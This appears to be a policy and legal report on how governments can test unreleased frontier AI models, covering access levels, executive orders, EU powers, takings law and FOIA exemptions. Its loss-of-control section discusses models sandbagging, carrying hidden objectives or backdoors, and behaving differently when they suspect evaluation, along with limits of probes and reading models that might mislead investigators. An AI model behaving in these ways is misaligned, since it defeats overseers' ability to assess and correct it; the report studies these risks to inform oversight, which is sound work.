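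The investigators also lacked the time and staff to read all the transcripts they had. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credits from the company. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. An agency that plans to work from records on a developer's premises should therefore negotiate for the records, computing power, and a trustworthy model to help read them.

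### Four questions about loss of control

Loss-of-control risk is the danger that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they will be unable to stop it. An agency cannot test for this directly, but it can break the problem into four narrower questions. The table gives the least access that could plausibly be enough to answer each one, based on the evidence so far.

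| Question | Tests | Least access that could answer it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a dangerous capability, such as breaking out of a secure system? | Difficult tasks, with tools and repeated attempts, scored by experts | Black-box use of a helpful-only version, with its reasoning text visible and classifiers switched off | Whether better prompts or further training would bring out more |
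| Does it have a hidden objective? | Varied prompts that get around its trained answers; a search of its training data | Black-box use with control over the raw text the model receives, plus an agreed search of the data on the developer's machines | Whether it has an objective that left no recognisable trace in the data |
| Does it behave differently under test? | Comparison of tests with real use; probes that look for deception | Reasoning text, records of real use, and activations from one layer through an interface | Whether a probe trained on staged deception would recognise the real thing |
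| Are the developer's safety claims true? | Repeats of some of the developer's own tests; cross-checks of its records; interviews | Internal test reports, original logs and staff, with enough use of the model to repeat the tests | Whether the developer withheld records or never kept them |

How much access the agency needs for the capability question depends partly on the answer it gets. If a model breaks out of a test system even once, that proves it can, and black-box access was enough. If the model fails, the agency has learned less, because the tester may have used poor prompts or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Before relying on a reassuring result, the agency may therefore need to train the model a little on relevant tasks to see whether the ability appears. Charnock and colleagues class this fine-tuning as grey-box access, and a developer can offer it through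 an interface. They also suggest that seeing word probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period, because the tester can estimate how often a model would do something from fewer replies.

The recommendation to search the training data for signs of hidden objectives conflicts with an argument by Charnock and colleagues, who expect backdoors to remain very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has the full dataset. Lamerton and Roger's results give some reason for more optimism, at least when the planted examples look suspicious to a reader. If the search finds nothing and the agency still has grounds for concern, it could ask to examine activations. It should not treat a clean result there as proof that the model has no hidden objective either, because white-box tools performed unevenly in AuditBench.

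The evidence is thinnest on whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Apollo found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but raised the concern that this might be because the model recognised that it was being evaluated. Reasoning text may reveal that a model suspects a test, but checking it would miss a model that doesn't mention its suspicions there. Records of real use offer an independent comparison, though there may be few for an unreleased model. Activations could help in principle, since a model might represent the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. But the lie-detection results suggest that a probe can do very well on its training examples and poorly on anything else.

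Checking a developer's safety claims may require extensive access to the company but very little to the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should study the model, see internal records and interview staff, with access in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. They describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but they do not think the top two are feasible yet. For now an agency has to take some of the company's statements on trust, as METR's investigators did when OpenAI assured them that their transcripts were unredacted. The agency should also state the model version and conditions to which its conclusion applies, since a later update to the model or its safeguards could make it wrong.

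The agency doesn't need to hold the weights to answer any of the four questions, as long as it can trust the developer to run the agreed tests on the right model. It might want its own copy if it had reason to doubt that, or if its test questions were classified and it could not show them to the developer. Both concerns are about who controls the computer that runs the test, and they can arise with even the simplest black-box test.

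## Setting the legal terms on which material is handed over

An agency can ask a developer for access or, where a legislature has given it the power, demand it. A developer can refuse a request, so the agency has to offer protections good enough to persuade it. A demand binds even an unwilling developer, but the only protections guaranteed are those the legislature wrote into the law, which may be very limited. No US federal statute yet requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. The European Commission has been able to demand access since August 2026.

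### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Section 3 sets the terms on which developers may show the federal government their unreleased models.

Under clause (a), agencies must develop a classified method for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

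Clause (b) orders a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and they can help choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The 20 business days of testing that Charnock and colleagues recommend would take up nearly all of the 30 days.

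This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These could answer most of the developers' objections. For example, insider-risk rules deal with disloyal staff, and limits on use could stop another agency from using a tester's findings in a contract dispute. But the order does not define any of the requirements or "access", which could mean a login or a copy of the weights. The list also omits the return or deletion of material after the 30 days, notice of a breach, and compensation.

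The order also leaves a gap because its protections cover access only to models that already qualify. Officials would presumably need to test a model to determine whether it qualifies, and the order attaches no protections to that stage. A developer would be wise to get a confidentiality agreement before it begins.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so an agency can't use the section to hold up a release. But the government has other ways to apply pressure. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists procurement, research funding and export controls among them, and a developer that depends on federal contracts may find it expensive to refuse.

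Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer whose model leaked could not sue for breach of the order's confidentiality requirement. To sue, it would need a separate, signed agreement containing the same requirement.

### The unpublished August framework

The order left the details to a framework due by August 1. The White House has not published the finished framework, so outsiders know its contents only from people who spoke to journalists.

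According to Axios's sources, the framework limits government employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it does not clearly define either phrase.

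If the report is accurate, the reference to storage suggests more strongly than anything NIST has published that the government expects to hold copies of some models, because a model that stays on the developer's servers needs no government storage. But the sources may have been describing secure environments that the developers would run.

Axios also reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This timing suits developers, who would expose fewer experimental versions, but is less useful to testers because a nearly finished model normally has its safeguards in place. It is not publicly known whether testers would also get a helpful-only version.

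Large developers apparently had some influence over the terms. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Neither article indicates whether they also negotiated over confidentiality.

### Compulsion in the United States

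President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government on their training activities, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. It did not require them to hand over the weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to make the reports regular but never finished it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

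The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would go much further. On request, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to give the Energy Department the code, training data, weights, and detailed information about the architecture and training. A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The duty does not depend on release, so it would also apply to a company that kept its model for internal use.

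In return, the developer would get a formal report of the test results. The bill has no provisions on who may see the weights, where the department must keep them, whether it may share them, or when it must delete them. It limits requests to material "necessary to carry out the program" but gives developers no procedure for contesting a request. The lack of such a procedure was a large part of Giancarlo's objection to Regulation AT. The bill would also task the department with developing options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", which might reasonably make a developer hesitate to hand over its weights.

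The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors. Six House members from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have access to whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could require the auditor to work on the premises and forbid it to copy, keep or remove anything.

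The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These developers could impose security rules on the organisation only if the rules were reasonable and narrowly tailored. In its report, the organisation would have to describe any material limits on its access.

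A new Under Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General could still ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which the developer and the verifier would each have to keep for at least five years. The bill does not define the supporting materials, but they would probably be test logs and internal documents rather than weights. Private companies would therefore hold developers' secrets for years, and the security of those secrets would depend largely on regulations that the department has yet to write.

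State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports. Under one subsection, they would get redacted copies, but another would let them receive the original assessment reports. The bill's exemption from public-records requests applies only to requests made under federal law.

A developer that denied a verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This emergency power does not include a right to take a copy of the model.

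A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies also relies on private auditors. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If this approach prevails, contracts between developers and auditors will set many of the important confidentiality terms, and the government will mostly see reports.

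### The European Union's powers

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or after its scientific panel issues an alert about systemic risk, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

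It is less clear whether the Commission can demand weights. The Commission's official page on the provision, *Article 92*, describes access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* and MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* both report that a draft of the procedural rules explicitly listed weights, along with internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final rules open by repeating the Act's wording, which does not settle whether the draft's list survived. Even if it did not, the Commission could argue that weights fall under "further appropriate technical means and tools". A developer could reply that EU law requires proportionate measures, and that an interface would be enough for the evaluation.

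In exchange, Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. The Commission must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once it no longer needs it. The duty of confidentiality extends to anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include outside experts. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. These terms are much better than those in the American Senate bill, although the article does not specify how strong the cybersecurity must be.

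The Commission began by requesting information rather than access to models. By August 26 it had asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The first sensitive material it receives this way is therefore likely to be training details and descriptions of security.

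### What a developer could claim after a leak

American law on this question starts with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a Supreme Court case from 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. It sued because the law allowed the agency to use the data when assessing competitors' products and to disclose some of it to the public. The court held that trade secrets are property, so the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay if it takes them for public use.

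Whether the EPA had taken anything depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not address confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim. The court did not accept that the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, amounted to a promise. Between October 1972 and September 1978, companies could mark their data as trade secrets and the law barred the agency from disclosing them. Breaking that explicit promise could be a taking. After September 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto submitted it anyway to get its products registered, so it again had no claim.

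A developer with a signed promise of confidentiality would be in much the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. A developer that relied on Executive Order 14409 alone would be in a far weaker position. Like the early pesticide law, the Senate bill contains no provision on confidentiality, and the Trade Secrets Act would not fill that gap. However, the bill would require even developers with no plans to release their models to hand over material, so the government would struggle to argue that they had made a voluntary exchange.

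*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) may also help developers. Raisin growers challenged a rule that made them give part of their crop to the government. The Supreme Court ruled for the growers and rejected the idea that permission to sell raisins was a special benefit for which they had given up their right to compensation. It distinguished Monsanto's case by saying that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or a dangerous pesticide, and the government's reasons for testing the model would support the comparison to a pesticide.

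The court would not grant an injunction against the disclosure because Monsanto could seek compensation. The ruling also concerned deliberate government actions. If a foreign spy stole weights from an agency, a court would probably not find a taking, because the government had neither intended nor authorised the theft. *Monsanto* is therefore most useful against misuse by the government itself, such as giving weights to a competing developer.

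A developer could bring a contract claim over a theft if the agency had promised specific security measures and failed to provide them. It would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but generally can't order an agency to return or delete a model. The developer would have to show that the agreement was a binding contract and that the official who signed it had the authority to do so. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI might not be binding, since they are memoranda of understanding, which often record shared intentions without creating obligations. The developer would also have to prove its losses and that the stolen copy came from the agency rather than from the developer's own servers.

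Suing the government for negligence is harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims but excludes those based on officials' policy judgements, which might include how much to spend on security. But in 2005 a federal appeals court allowed a drug company's claim to proceed after the Food and Drug Administration posted the company's trade secrets on its website, because the agency had no discretion to disclose them. By the same reasoning, a regulation that specified exactly how an agency must store weights would give a developer a better claim than a general instruction to keep them safe. The act does not cover independent contractors, so a developer would have to sue a contractor separately.

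A developer could seek damages from the EU for a sufficiently serious breach of the Commission's duties. In 1985 the EU's top court ordered the Commission to compensate Stanley Adams, an informant whose identity it had failed to protect, but only for half his losses because he had been careless too.

### A checklist of terms

An agency and a developer need to settle the terms before the developer hands over any material, because no court can retrieve a model once thieves have copied it. Morgan Lewis advises developers to examine confidentiality, permitted uses, cybersecurity, insider-risk protections, and the scope and duration of access. An agency could draft its agreement from the same list and add the terms that Executive Order 14409 leaves out.

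| Term | What the agreement should settle |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The question the tests will answer, and a ban on using the material for procurement, litigation or building another model |
| Permitted users | The people or roles with access, including contractors and staff from other agencies, and any limits on their later work for competitors |
| Onward sharing | Which agencies, foreign governments or trusted partners may receive each type of material, whether the developer must consent, and how much warning it gets before a disclosure to Congress or a court |
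| Retention | A separate end date for the model, the developer's documents, and the agency's own notes and results |
| Return or destruction | Who deletes the material, including backups and any versions the testers have trained further, and who certifies that they have done so |
| Notice of breach | A deadline in hours, starting from a reasonable suspicion, and a named contact on each side |
| Liability | Confirmation that the agreement is a binding contract, the security failures that would breach it, and how to calculate damages |

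The agreement should cover everyone who might have access to the material, because more organisations could become involved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, since the NSA currently both sets and applies the threshold for covered models. This could make the assessments more credible, but the agreement would have to bind each centre. According to the article, there are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a developer should ask for a say in each choice rather than approve a general category.

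An agency can't promise to destroy everything, because federal records law restricts what it may delete and it needs its findings to justify its decisions. It could treat the weights and the developer's documents as a loan and keep its own report, written to include as few technical secrets as possible. Its lawyers would need to check that the records rules permit this before the agency signs an agreement.

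An agency could agree by contract to notify a developer within 72 hours if it loses the developer's material. The FRONTIER Act would set the same deadline for developers to report a theft of weights to the Commerce Department, but the bill places no matching duty on the government.

Liability will probably be the hardest term to agree on. The Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from promising to pay more than Congress has appropriated, so an agency can't agree to cover whatever losses follow from a model's theft. It could agree to a capped sum within its budget, or ask Congress to authorise more. Neither is likely to come close to the value of a frontier model, so a developer may do better to press for fewer copies and shorter retention.

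## Keeping submitted material out of public-records disclosure

An agency that promises a developer confidentiality is still bound by the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone, including a competitor or a foreign citizen, may file a request without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 business days to decide what it will release. It may withhold only what falls under one of the act's nine exemptions. A confidentiality agreement therefore helps mainly as evidence that an exemption applies.

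Many requesters wait far longer than 20 days. The government's backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, when people filed 1.7 million requests, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026). The delay doesn't reliably protect developers, because a requester can sue once the deadline has passed. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, which may make requests for test reports more common.

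### What counts as an agency record

FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989). An agency's right to see data does not by itself make the data an agency record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors asked for the raw data from a government-funded diabetes study. The Court held that the data were not agency records because the funding agency, though entitled to copies, had never obtained them.

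If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers and CAISI tests the model through an interface, a FOIA request should not reach the weights, but it would still reach the testers' prompts, saved outputs, notes, and emails.

A copy held by CAISI counts as an agency record under FOIA only if CAISI controls it. To decide control, the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, considers whether the creator meant to keep control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the material as it likes, how much its staff have relied on it, and how far it has become part of the agency's files. An agreement that lends the weights for named tests and requires their return would help the developer on the first two factors, but the testers' reliance on the model would count against the developer. An agency would be wise to assume that the copy is a record and have an exemption ready.

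Whether FOIA applies also depends on which White House office receives the material. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a case over the White House testing framework, treats both the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy as agencies under the act. A 1996 appeals court ruling held that the National Security Council is not an agency, so FOIA would not cover material held only by its staff. That would do little to reassure a developer whose main worry is how the White House might use the material.

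### Exemption 4 and trade secrets

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the federal government and that is privileged or confidential.

Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that general trade-secret law protects information only if it is secret and commercially valuable because it is secret. This can cover much more than weights and algorithms. His examples include system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model), research ideas, and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability might qualify.

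The appeals court in Washington uses a narrower definition for FOIA. Since 1983 it has defined a trade secret as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. Training code easily fits this definition and weights probably do too, but a customer list does not. A developer rarely needs to show that its material is a trade secret, though, because the exemption also covers other confidential business information.

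Until 2019, most courts followed *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, a 1974 appeals court decision that treated submitted information as confidential if disclosure would probably cause the submitter substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain similar information in future. Agencies and companies often had to produce evidence about how competitors would use each document.

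*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) replaced that test. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual shops took in from food stamps. After a trial, a judge ordered the figures released, finding that competitors might gain something from them but that the harm would not be substantial. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The majority found no requirement of substantial competitive harm in the text of the exemption. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the other three justices, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

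The decision probably mattered less for material that developers volunteer than for material an agency compels. The appeals court in Washington had protected volunteered information since 1992 if the company would not customarily release it to the public. After *Argus Leader*, the same approach applies to compelled submissions, which would matter if Congress passed a law like the Senate bill.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government's assurance of confidentiality is essential, so a developer should get one in writing before submitting anything. The confidentiality requirement in Executive Order 14409 would help, but a signed promise that covers each type of material would be better evidence.

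A later case about aircraft safety suggests how courts might treat AI testing. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the passenger group Flyers Rights requested the technical documents that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had used to decide whether the plane could fly again. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington let the agency withhold them under Exemption 4 because Boeing kept the information private and the FAA had assured it of confidentiality, an assurance that officials' public promises of transparency did not cancel. The court also let the FAA withhold its own comments where they would have revealed Boeing's information. The public's strong interest in the plane's safety did not change the outcome, because Exemption 4 does not require judges to weigh it.

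### Notice to the developer

President Reagan's Executive Order 12600 of 1987 gives companies a chance to object before an agency releases their confidential commercial information. A developer can mark material as sensitive when submitting it. If someone later requests the material and the agency thinks it may have to release it, the agency must notify the developer and allow a reasonable time for objections. If the agency rejects the objections, it must explain why in writing and warn the developer before the release date. It must also tell the developer if the requester sues.

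The order creates no right that a developer can enforce in court, and each agency writes its own procedures. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published its proposed rules, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, only in March 2026. Many agencies treat a confidentiality marking as expired after ten years unless the submitter has asked for a longer period. Expiry is unlikely to matter for a model's weights, but a developer might still be using the same training or security methods by then.

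A developer would do better to mark material as confidential selectively than to mark every page. It should be able to explain each marking, since an agency that has to defend withholding the material in court will need those reasons.

### Foreseeable harm and partial release

Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. This requirement restores part of the harm test that *Argus Leader* removed. The Supreme Court did not have to reconcile the two because the newspaper had filed its request before the 2016 change.

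Courts have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. In 2019, one federal judge in California held that the loss of confidentiality was enough, while another required harm to the submitter's commercial interests. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the appeals court in New York also required commercial harm, but it let the agency withhold parts of a drug company's application because competitors could have used them. A developer should be able to meet this standard for weights or training methods, but might not be able to for a document that would only embarrass it.

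The agency could argue instead that it doesn't need to prove harm because the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the disclosure. Relying on this argument alone would be risky, since courts have continued to examine harm in Exemption 4 cases.

Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so one confidential paragraph does not justify withholding a 40-page report. An agency can make the separation easier by putting the developer's secrets in an annex and writing the main report so that it makes sense without them.

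### Lawsuits by requesters and developers

A requester who sues has several advantages. In a case over a request to the Justice Department, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that a court reviews an agency's refusal afresh and that the agency must justify it. The agency usually does so with sworn statements and a *Vaughn* index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The court also wrote that judges should read exemptions narrowly, although the Supreme Court, in *Argus Leader*, had called for a "fair reading" of Exemption 4.

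A developer that wants to stop an agency from releasing its records has to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, rather than under FOIA. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the car maker tried to stop the Defense Department from releasing reports about the company's workforce. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, so Chrysler could not sue under FOIA. It could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act either. But it could ask a court to review the decision to release under the Administrative Procedure Act, because an agency may not act contrary to law.

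Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act does. If an agency concludes that Exemption 4 covers a document, it therefore generally can't choose to release it.

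These lawsuits, known as reverse-FOIA suits, are harder for a developer to win than an ordinary FOIA case is for a requester. The court normally looks only at the record the agency had and asks whether the agency's decision was reasonable. A developer should therefore put its best evidence in its first objection. It would also need to ask for an emergency order blocking release, because winning after publication would be of little use.

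The Trade Secrets Act also has gaps. It applies to federal officials and a few other groups but not to most contractors, who need their own confidentiality agreements. It is less clear that the Act would stop one agency from passing material to another, which a developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might fear most.

### Classified material and research agreements

Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. It is among the strongest exemptions because courts usually defer to officials on whether a disclosure would be dangerous. But the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It could classify its own findings about a model's cyber abilities, and probably a copy of the weights on a government network, but it would find it much harder to classify weights that had never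 left the developer.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids disclosure. One especially broad such statute, a 1959 law, protects information about the NSA's activities. If the White House moved model testing from CAISI to the NSA, as some officials wanted, the public would be much less likely to obtain the results.

Congress could write a similar protection for AI testing. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) shows the usual wording. It would let officials use the covered information only for a stated purpose and require them to withhold it from the public "without discretion". A clause like this would spare a developer most of the argument over whether its material is confidential and whether disclosure would cause harm. It could also hide far more than necessary, unless Congress limited it to material from developers, excluding the agency's own rules and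 conclusions.

Federal law already gives special protection to information from cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute resources to a research project. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner through the work. For up to five years, it can also protect the project's results from disclosure if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. This could cover an agency's own test findings, which Exemption 4 protects less reliably.

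It is uncertain whether CAISI's agreements qualify. NIST can sign CRADAs, but it called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding and has not published their text. They may still qualify despite the name, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties contribute to a specified research effort. A developer could avoid the uncertainty by asking NIST to use a CRADA and cite the statute in it.

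### A sample request

Suppose a journalist asks CAISI for the weights of a closed model, a summary of its training data, CAISI's test report, and the agreement with the developer. The developer has marked its documents and has a written promise of confidentiality. CAISI ran the tests on an unclassified system.

| Item | Probable result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld completely | Not an agency record if the developer hosts them; otherwise Exemption 4 |
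| Training-data summary | Mostly withheld | Exemption 4, except for facts the developer has already published |
| Test report | Released in part | CAISI's methods and general findings are its own; details that reveal the developer's secrets fall under Exemption 4 |
| Agreement | Mostly released | The government's own commitments are rarely a company's secret; technical annexes and security procedures may be |

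A request for the weights is the easiest to refuse. Courts don't make agencies release fragments that have no meaning on their own, even though a requester could argue that CAISI is able to separate out a few million harmless numbers.

The training-data summary needs closer reading because developers already have to publish some of this information. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a public summary of the content used for training. CAISI would have to compare the two documents and release anything the developer had already made public. A list of unpublished data sources would probably stay secret if competitors could learn from it. If the developer's real concern was lawsuits from copyright holders, it is less certain that a court would accept this as the kind of harm Exemption 4 is meant to prevent.

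The test report is the hardest item to withhold. Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person", which includes a company but not the agency itself. In 2010 the appeals court in New York refused to apply it to the Federal Reserve's records of its own emergency loans to banks. CAISI's scores for the model could also fall outside the exemption, even if the developer objects to their release. CAISI could withhold drafts and internal recommendations under Exemption 5, which protects an agency's deliberations and legal advice, but that exemption generally does not cover the factual results in a final report.

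This leaves a gap for dangerous findings. Suppose CAISI discovers prompts that make the model give useful instructions for a chemical weapon and describes them in an unclassified report. Agencies used to withhold sensitive internal material under Exemption 2, which concerns personnel rules, but the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about data and maps used to store explosives safely. Exemption 7(F) protects information that could endanger someone's life, but only in law-enforcement records. CAISI could argue that the prompts would reveal confidential details of the developer's safeguards, as the FAA argued about its comments on Boeing's documents. Classifying the finding, if it qualifies, or doing the tests under a CRADA would be safer.

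The agreement should be mostly public because its terms come from negotiation rather than from the developer alone. CAISI could remove employees' names under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, and might also remove the name of an unannounced model. If even the model's existence was secret, CAISI could refuse to confirm or deny having records about it.

### The dispute over the White House framework

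The government has been far less forthcoming in the one prominent FOIA case about its current testing programme. On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework that the White House had just finished, the framework's legal basis, and the names of the companies involved. It also asked about the terms, members and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

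The group sued on September 1 in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* (No. 26-3064). Protect Democracy asked the court in its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) to make the agencies handle the request faster. ONCD already had a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, although it had received only 13 new ones (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026).

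On September 15 the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request. It now wanted the text of the framework, documents identifying the "trusted partners" with early access to models, records giving AI companies the terms of GOLD EAGLE, and records on the legal authority for both programmes. On October 30 the government refused to release any of these records, despite the two sides' September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

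Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and index, which Protect Democracy posted on its site. The four agencies had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and said there was nothing in them they could reasonably separate and release:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", for which the government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5
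- a May 24 draft of an executive order about AI security, also seven pages long, for which it claimed Exemption 5
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that identified trusted partners, for which it claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 4

The main dispute is about the government's own rules. Protect Democracy did not ask for weights, training details or test results, and its complaint excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. If the court ordered the release of a framework that only described procedures, the release might not expose any of a developer's technical information.

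The 28 messages do involve some commercial information. The government argues that it drew the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. This claim is plausible, since customer lists are a common example of confidential business information. But the government also decides which customers get early access, and the public has an interest in knowing how it chooses them. Officials might be able to release the messages with the names removed.

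The claims about the framework look weaker, at least from the outside. A White House official had told Axios in August that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy. The government can classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter procedures that involve senior officials, so the court will presumably want to know when the government classified the framework. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with it. Review procedures do not obviously belong in that category, although the framework might contain some information that does.

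Exemption 5 mainly protects discussions inside the government before it makes a decision. The May draft fits this description well because it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The July framework was apparently final, and officials had gone over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August, as Forlini (2026) reported. The government also claims that the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, protects the framework. In 2013, however, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the president's close advisers.

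By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. In a coalition letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), some of the critics concede that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but call for it to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

### Congress, inspectors general and courts

FOIA's exemptions do not let an agency withhold information from Congress. A committee can ask an agency for a developer's documents and subpoena them if the agency refuses. In 1980 the appeals court in Washington refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving companies' trade secrets to congressional committees, and presumed that the committees would handle them responsibly. The commission gave the companies ten days' notice, and a developer could ask for similar notice in its agreement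 with an agency. If a committee published the secrets, the developer would have almost no remedy, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work.

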